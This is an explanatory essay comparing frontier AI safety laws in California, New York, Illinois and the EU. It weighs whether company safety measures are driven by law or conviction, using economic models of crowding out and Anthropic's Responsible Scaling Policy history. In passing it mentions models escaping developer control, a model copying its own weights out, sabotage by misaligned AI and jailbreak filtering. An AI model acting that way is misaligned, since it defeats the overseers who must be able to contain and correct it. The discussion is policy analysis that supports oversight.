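# Do AI developers choose safety measures because the law requires them or because they think they work?

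## What the law requires of AI developers and what it leaves to them

A mitigation is any measure an AI developer takes to limit the harm its systems can do. Before releasing a model, a company might have biologists test whether it can coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It might also filter the model's replies, for instance by using a second, smaller model to check each one and block instructions for making nerve gas. Companies also restrict access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with the limited release of Mythos, a model able to find software vulnerabilities on its own. They monitor use, looking for accounts that keep asking for help with malware. Many of the largest companies also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do once a model reaches a set level of danger.

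AI developers adopt safety measures for different reasons, and those reasons matter to anyone who writes rules. If developers do only what a statute requires, the public's safety depends on how good the statute is. If they mostly follow their own judgement, a weak statute may matter less than it seems, and a badly drafted one could do harm by drawing staff and money away from better measures. Distinguishing between these cases starts with knowing what the law requires.

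### Four laws that bind frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois each have a statute for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Part of the European Union's AI Act also sets rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, though most of the Act deals with other matters, such as AI used in hiring or credit scoring. The state statutes and that part of the Act mainly concern rare and very large harms. Other harms, such as fraud or a chatbot's effect on a distressed teenager, fall mostly under other rules.

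California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

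California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, lists ten topics the framework must cover. These include the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow and excludes a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

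Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the "large" category.

A company that breaks its own framework violates the statute, but the statute sets hardly any standard for what the framework must contain. A developer whose framework commits it to have outside biologists test every new model breaks the law if it skips that test. A competitor whose framework provides only for an internal review need not use outside biologists at all, as long as it has described its approach to using third parties. Either company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, points out in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the words "foreseeable" and "material", which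 also appear in New York's law, let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice, explains that the state deliberately lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise. The state requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that officials can check their claims and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

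New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it close to the California text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out the remaining differences. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines start at $1 million and reach $3 million for repeat violations. The Department of Financial Services may also write further rules, a broad power that the responsible agency in California lacks. The wording differs slightly too. Under the official text in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's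 version requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. How much New York's wording adds will probably depend on the department's rules.

Illinois went further on checking compliance by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Incident reporting, again within 72 hours, starts on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Under the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditor and developer may hold no financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the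 findings, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework and disclosure duties, but the text does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

The European Union regulates more models. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds as of May 2026. These counts are estimates because developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training.

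The Act gives developers of these models four extra duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate its risks, to report serious incidents and to keep it secure. CSIS observes that the wording is broad and omits specific compliance measures. The EU Code of Practice of 2025 provides the detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

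Signatories to the Code accept more than any American state requires. They must consider harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Before putting a model on the European market, they must send the AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must engage outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model. Signatories must also protect their weights against non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. But the Code mostly sets aims or procedures. It does not prescribe a particular filter or a pass mark for a test, and each company proposes its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

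These European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to add mitigations or withdraw the model. The California and Illinois statutes give no official a comparable power.

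| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for revenue above $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional; company discloses its extent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional; company discloses its extent | $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
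| SB 315 (Illinois) | As California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yearly audit of compliance | $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

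### Federal pre-emption

American state laws on AI may not last. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law, and SB 53 says that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

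Two drafts followed in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would replace them with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That would be a much heavier obligation than any now in force in the states. Smith (2026), writing after the November midterm elections in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treats a federal standard as only a possibility and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

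Apart from statutes, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies that choose to take part give the government access to their models before release. But on 12 June, according to CSIS, the government issued an export-control directive that barred people without US citizenship from accessing Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. This is a rare case of an American authority imposing a specific restriction on access instead of asking for a plan.

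### How company practice became law

The central duty in all these laws began as a voluntary practice. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which eventually had 20 signatories. They promised to publish frameworks, to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and companies kept them unevenly. CSIS cites an independent tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for its performance and the other leading developers a C or worse.

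Legislators then made the practice compulsory. The findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, and the New York State Assembly (2026) put the same finding into its amending bill. In both bills, legislators justified the requirement on the grounds that some developers' disclosures were neither consistent nor sufficient. If so, the statutes should change those developers' behaviour much more than that of the companies already following the practice.

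Most stricter proposals failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A requirement to use outside evaluators was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final vote. In New York, the version Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a model, as Cybersecurity Law Report notes. The March amendments repealed that version, so the duty to have safeguards, rather than just describe them, never took effect. According to CSIS, the most demanding bills failed, and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The Illinois audit is the main exception.

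The influence also ran from governments to companies. CSIS calls the process coevolution, because the same few companies, academics and campaign groups took part in the European and American negotiations at about the same time. In 2025, Anthropic published a model transparency framework for legislators to draw on. A match between a company's practice and the law therefore does not by itself show which came first.

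### Four tests for what drives a measure

Compliance with a legal duty cannot explain a safety measure adopted before the duty existed. The frameworks of 2023, for example, came two years before SB 53. But companies can anticipate laws. SB 1047 was pending in the California legislature by the spring of 2024, so a developer that adopted a measure that summer may have been preparing for a statute or trying to prevent one. Illinois offers a clearer case for the near future, because a developer that commissions a full compliance audit well before 2028 will do so before any American state requires one.

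Lawyers probably decided the form of a framework that covers SB 53's ten topics in order and adopts its figure of 50 deaths. But copied wording is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. Legislators borrowed from companies, so a shared phrase is evidence of the law's influence only if the company's earlier documents lacked it. A company can also follow the statute word for word in a document without changing what its engineers do.

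One way to tell whether the law drives a safety measure is to check whether the same company acts differently where the law differs. Suppose a developer tests for manipulation only when it plans to sell a model in Europe, where the Code covers that risk, and skips the test for models it releases only in the United States. That would be strong evidence that it tests because of the law, since the company, its staff and its technology are the same. Uniform behaviour is harder to interpret, because one worldwide process often costs less than two, so a company may apply the strictest rule everywhere. From January 2027, incident reports will provide a small test of whether a developer that must report to New York within 72 hours sends California its copy on the same day, even though California's deadline is later.

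One way to test a developer's motives is to see whether it keeps a safety measure where no law requires it. Many such cases remain, including models below the computing threshold and companies below the revenue threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it, so a company that files these reports has some reason other than the statute's penalties. If Congress suspended the state laws for three years, that would be an unusually good test, though an imperfect one because the European duties would still apply. Developers might also keep a measure out of habit or because dropping it would look bad.

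### Liability, customers, reputation and staff

Passing all four tests would show that a rule was not the reason a company adopted a measure. The company might still have adopted it because of other pressures, rather than because it thought the measure worked.

Liability is separate from regulation, though the two are easily confused. The statutes above set rules in advance, and a company can breach them even if nobody is harmed. Liability arises when an injured person sues. In an ordinary negligence case, the court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, a standard that isn't spelled out as a list of specific steps. Illinois gives private individuals no right to sue over a breach of SB 315, but both SB 315 and SB 53 leave existing legal remedies intact, so a company that has met every reporting duty can still lose a negligence case. The $1 million ceiling does not apply to damages.

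Liability can push a developer towards measures that work, because a court may ask which precautions were known and affordable. It can also favour precautions that look good in court, or discourage staff from writing down risks that a claimant's lawyers might later find. Liability complicates the timing test too, because the law may still be the reason for a measure that predates every AI statute if the company feared a lawsuit.

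Customers can also require safety measures, since a bank or hospital that builds on a model can write testing and security terms into the contract. Developers would guard their model weights even if no statute required it, because a thief who copied the weights would have the product. Concern for reputation gives companies a reason to publish a safety framework, which outsiders can see and grade, but less reason to spend money on controls that no outsider can observe.

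Staff can see those controls, and researchers who think their employer is careless can object, leave or go to the authorities. SB 53 strengthens this pressure somewhat. A large developer must let employees who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. It must tell them each month what it has done about the report, and share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

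## How a fixed standard can push out a better safety measure

A company whose staff, customers and reputation already push it towards good safety work still has a limited number of engineers, biologists and security specialists. Any new legal duty takes up some of their time. If that time comes out of work that was preventing more harm, the company's models become less safe even though it fully complies with the law. This effect, called crowding out, is the loss of a more effective measure because money, staff or attention goes to one that a rule requires.

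### Rewarding the measurable task

This argument comes from the economics of employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who want a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example was the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests mostly don't measure, and to drill pupils in the basic skills that the tests cover. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave her geography classes answers to the state test to improve her own rating.

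In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. Moving an hour from an unrewarded task to a rewarded one raises the bonus without making the work more burdensome, so the worker keeps moving hours until the unrewarded task gets none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can tell whether the job finishes on time but has no good measure of care, such as courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some care. A bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to spend no time on care, and the homeowner gets nothing of value. With a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to split the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable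 and easy to measure.

A regulator is in the homeowner's position, and an AI developer is in the contractor's. An official in Sacramento can check whether a company has published a safety framework and a summary of its test results, but would find it much harder to check whether the company's monitoring would catch a patient attacker. The comparison is loose because a bonus influences every hour of the working week, while most safety rules set a minimum. A company that has met the minimum gains nothing from doing more of the same, so the damage depends on how high the minimum is.

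The contractor result also assumes that people don't mind working up to a point, so they will do some work without a bonus. If the contractor would do nothing for a fixed fee, this argument for avoiding bonuses would fail. Similarly, a safety rule can crowd out only measures that a company was already taking or would soon have taken.

A fixed standard doesn't have to crowd out a better safety measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measurable task is more worthwhile when that task and the others make each other easier. For example, a developer that builds software to run a mandated test may find that its researchers can use the same software for their own experiments. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, much as an AI company does when it hires a compliance team and leaves its researchers alone. That works for paperwork, but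 less well for a test that only a few virologists know how to run.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a safety team has 100 staff-weeks to spend before a model's release. It can spend them on a fixed set of tests, which a new rule may require, or on a system for monitoring how customers use the model, which the team prefers. Call the weeks spent on the tests *a* and the weeks spent on monitoring *b*. The harm avoided, in invented units, is

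3√a + 5√b

The square roots represent diminishing returns, so spending four times as many weeks on either measure avoids only twice as much harm. The number in front of √b is larger because monitoring avoids more harm than testing does in the same number of weeks.

A team that is free to choose will move weeks between the measures until one more week on either would avoid the same amount of harm. That happens when 3/(2√a) equals 5/(2√b), which makes *b* about 2.8 times *a*. The team then spends about 26 weeks on the tests and 74 on monitoring, and avoids 58.3 units of harm.

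A rule then requires at least 60 weeks of tests, which leaves only 40 for monitoring, and the total falls to 54.9. At this point one more week of monitoring would avoid about twice as much harm as the last week of testing did, but the team can't swap them without breaking the rule. A rule requiring only 20 weeks of tests would have changed nothing, because the team was already doing 26. Companies are in roughly that position when legislators copy their existing practice into law.

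These figures assume that the budget stays at 100 weeks, but executives who learn that the law requires 60 weeks of tests may approve more staff instead of cutting the monitoring.

| Situation | Weeks on tests | Weeks on monitoring | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, 100 weeks | 26 | 74 | 58.3 |
| Rule, 100 weeks | 60 | 40 | 54.9 |
| Rule, about 109 weeks | 60 | 49 | 58.3 |
| Rule, 115 weeks | 60 | 55 | 60.3 |
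| Free choice, 115 weeks | 30 | 85 | 62.5 |
| Rule, company that did nothing before | 60 | 0 | 23.2 |

If the rule adds about nine weeks to the budget, the public is as well off as it was without the rule, and with a budget of 115 weeks it is better off. The team could do better still if it chose how to spend those 115 weeks, so the rule helps by enlarging the budget, despite how it makes the team divide it. For a company that had done no safety work, the rule adds 23.2 units, by far the largest gain in the table.

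A company in between may fare worst. Suppose it had chosen to spend 30 weeks on safety, divided in the best way, and was avoiding 31.9 units of harm. If it now spends the 60 mandated weeks and drops its monitoring to limit the cost, it avoids only 23.2 units, so its model is more dangerous even though it spends twice as long on safety. Whether a mandate helps or harms depends on the budget and on what the company would have done anyway, and a legislator usually knows little about either.

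In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues distinguish specific rules from broad principles. A principle might require only that a frontier model be "safe and secure", whereas a specific rule might require developers to fine-tune every model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

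In the staff-weeks example, ageing means that the number in front of √a shrinks while the rule stays the same. Suppose models improve and the mandated tests become too easy to reveal much, so that the 3 falls to 1. A team free to choose would move nearly all its time to monitoring and avoid 51.0 units. A team still bound to 60 weeks of tests would avoid 39.4. The annual gap between the two teams would more than triple, from 3.4 units to 11.6.

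### When a rule on one company weakens another's effort

Safety often depends on more than one company. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a smaller firm adapts it for uses such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this arrangement as a game between a "generalist" and a "specialist".

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next the generalist builds the model and brings its safety up to some level, written β₀. The specialist moves last and can raise safety further, to β₁, the level that reaches the public. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version their profits are

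Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how much safety work costs each company. The squares mean that each improvement costs more than the last.

If *r*, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then without any rule each adds 0.25 units of safety, the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If the regulator then requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the two companies already achieve together, the generalist can stop spending on safety. Before the rule, stopping would have reduced its profit, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the revenue would have halved. Now the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 on its own or leave the market. The generalist's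 profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the public gets a product with a safety level of 0.49 instead of 0.5.

That loss is tiny, but the same formulas produce larger ones. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so one just above 0.375 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. In the paper's own calculation, the companies also renegotiate their split after the announcement. The generalist then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and does half the safety work, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again ends at 0.49.

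Laufer and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. In the simple version of the game, some minimum for the specialist just below the unregulated level reduces safety however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist takes more of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety in this way, though one set far too high would make both companies walk away.

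Rules on both companies can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned with no rule. Without a regulator, the companies could have promised each other the same investments, but the specialist would have broken its promise, because it makes more profit by investing less once the generalist has spent its money. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

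In 49,686 simulated games where the companies invest in performance as well as safety, the harmful rules were again those that set a minimum just below the unregulated level and applied it mainly to the specialist. In a separate example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three markets, while a rule on the generalist alone raised it slightly in all three.

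California, New York and Illinois placed their frontier duties on the developers of general-purpose models, so the backfiring result doesn't imply that SB 53 will reduce safety. It is a better warning about laws that regulate hiring tools or medical chatbots but not the developer of the underlying model. The result is also purely theoretical. It assumes that safer products earn more, that a regulator can measure safety as a single number and that companies always comply. Under these assumptions, companies can't satisfy the law with the wrong kind of safety work, which was the problem in the staff-weeks example.

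### Anthropic's experience with its own rule

Anthropic provides some evidence of how a fixed standard redirects effort inside an AI company. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the policy, the company would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready.

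In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes how this worked in practice. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, which the company published on 24 February 2026. He has first-hand knowledge of the subject, but he is also defending a change he pushed for.

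Karnofsky credits the old policy for the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a model. The relevant standard, ASL-3, concerned help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy pressured them to. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the company's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on exemption requests, and made sure that partner companies selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public target with the leadership's support got them to work together, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same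 level of protection without something very similar.

In terms of the staff-weeks example, the policy increased the number of weeks available. It is less clear whether the extra weeks went to the right work, and Karnofsky says he is uncertain whether the result was worth all the effort. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

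Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that the company learned where its protections were weakest by gathering the evidence in one place. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is encouraging for laws such as SB 53, which rely heavily on disclosure, because having to explain decisions influenced Anthropic's engineering without dictating it.

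Karnofsky's account of security comes closer to describing crowding out. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so this limit would make them slow to steal. Karnofsky considers this focus a reasonable bet, and he thinks the policy helped the company build up its security staff. But he worries that Anthropic may have neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks.

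Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, but Karnofsky thinks protecting against that was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the company put much of its effort into a prominent measure that was either insufficient or unnecessary for meeting the standard.

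Staff generally understood the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could well reach the corresponding capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had reached those capabilities would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not yet capable enough to need the protections, or that the protections were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

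The staff-weeks example leaves out this effect because nobody in it can dispute whether the rule applies. Holmstrom and Milgrom do allow for workers who manipulate the figures that determine their pay. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, points to the same danger at Anthropic, since a company that faces serious consequences for admitting a risk has a reason not to admit it, and outsiders may be misled.

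The episode is only an analogy for law, because Anthropic wrote the rule for itself, no official enforced it, and the company could revise it whenever its leaders and board agreed. But Anthropic knew far more about its own systems than a legislator would, and by Karnofsky's account it still chose some targets badly, which suggests that a legislature could easily do worse. A statute is also usually harder to correct, though even this voluntary policy took a year to change after Karnofsky began pressing for it.

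In another respect, the analogy understates what law can do. Much of Karnofsky's objection is to one company pausing while its competitors carry on. A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove much of that objection, at least among the companies it covered. Anthropic now keeps its voluntary policy separate from a compliance document it wrote for the statutes.

### Whether companies should be free to change their minds

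Karnofsky argues for flexibility because AI changes fast and a company can find itself bound to something that no longer helps. He now prefers ambitious but achievable targets. Anthropic's new policy includes a roadmap of such targets, which the company describes as goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic has also dropped the language that implied it would pause on its own.

Many of his critics accept much of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects to how the company had presented it. Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and some used it to answer people who worried about the firm's part in the AI race. In his view, a company that can change a commitment at any time has not made one. Another commenter, aysja, argued that for many people the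 promise to pause was the main point of the policy, and that some had made career decisions because of it.

The old text was somewhat less firm than they remember. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

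More generally, critics want binding rules because people reason badly about questions in which they have a stake. A team months behind a competitor will find it easy to believe that one more test is unnecessary. If the company has settled the matter in advance, the team has less room to talk itself into a release. Karnofsky calls this concern fair up to a point. One commenter on his post was astonished that so few replies had mentioned how much money Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive stood to gain if the company went public.

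In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that public anger at a broken promise was the only thing that enforced the old policy, so it makes little sense to cite that anger as a reason to stop making promises. He agrees that goals are useful and make a company more likely to act, but he thinks they do little to bind a company that later decides it would rather not. He expects Anthropic to invest too little in precautions now that it no longer faces the prospect of having to stop. Chris Painter of METR worried about a gradual version of the same problem, in which danger builds up without any single moment setting off an alarm.

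The staff-weeks example shows that these critics would be right, and a fixed standard would help, when the company's judgement is further from the truth than the standard is. Suppose the team overrates monitoring, perhaps because it causes less delay than testing and everyone would like it to be enough. The true value is 5√a + 3√b, but the team still divides its time as before. Without a rule, it avoids 51.4 units of harm. The rule requiring 60 weeks of tests raises the total to 57.7.

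By Karnofsky's account, the old policy was meant to keep self-interest out of the decision to pause, but the pressure moved to the earlier decision about whether a model had crossed the line. Fixing the consequences in advance does little good if the same company decides when they apply. The new policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, and Karnofsky expects the company to report more honestly because a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. But Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

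Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, but that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They therefore recommend that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. They say that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong, for instance if regulators are no better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

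The American states have adopted the flexibility this advice recommends more fully than the supervision. Even in Illinois, the only state that requires an audit, auditors don't have to consider whether the same staff could have prevented more harm by doing different work.

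## Company safety frameworks after California made them binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to follow a safety framework it writes itself, so each had to decide by 1 January 2026 which of its promises to make legally enforceable. A company with a detailed voluntary policy could adopt it as its legal framework, but the attorney general could then sue over a skipped test. Or it could write a second, more guarded document for the law and keep the first as a statement of its aims. Anthropic wrote a second document before the law took effect. OpenAI did the same five months later, after a watchdog group accused it of breaking the law with a new model.

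### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and reflect the company's view of best practice, even where that view "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Anthropic issued five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 of 8 July was still current when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

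Anthropic explains in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". It means existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet SB 53's definition but would probably fall short of Anthropic's. The policy also covers AI that speeds up research enough to upset the global balance of power, but SB 53 covers that danger only if it leads to a single incident with enough deaths or damage.

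The documents also differ in the strength of their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, quotes parts of Anthropic's compliance document. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls that document "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because the compliance document defines levels of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and accused OpenAI.

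| Measure | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; early tiers for manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Mitigations | A general approach, with none tied to a risk tier, according to Gallagher | Named protections for each threshold |
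| Security | Regular tests and independent reviews of controls | Existing controls, plus research on defence against the best-resourced attackers |
| Regular reporting | Follows the law | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Revisions | Changelog and justification within 30 days | Board approval; new text public by the day it takes effect |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Staff complaints and board oversight |

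The legal document covers more kinds of harm than the voluntary policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 includes all of these. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, instead of expanding it to meet every legal obligation. The policy therefore doesn't cover all of the company's safety measures. For example, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April 2026, even though the policy sets no threshold for the hacking skills that made the model dangerous.

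The voluntary policy is much more specific about mitigations. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for customers with exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. For models that can automate Anthropic's own research, the company plans to log all critical development work in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and about once a year a third party must check whether the company followed its own procedures.

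The policy also separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic itself promises. It recommends that a developer whose models can automate research make a strong case that neither state-backed thieves nor its own staff with the most access could use them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because developers with weaker protections might then determine how fast AI advances. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Here Anthropic promises less than it thinks would work because of competition, not because of any law.

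### Revisions to the compliance document

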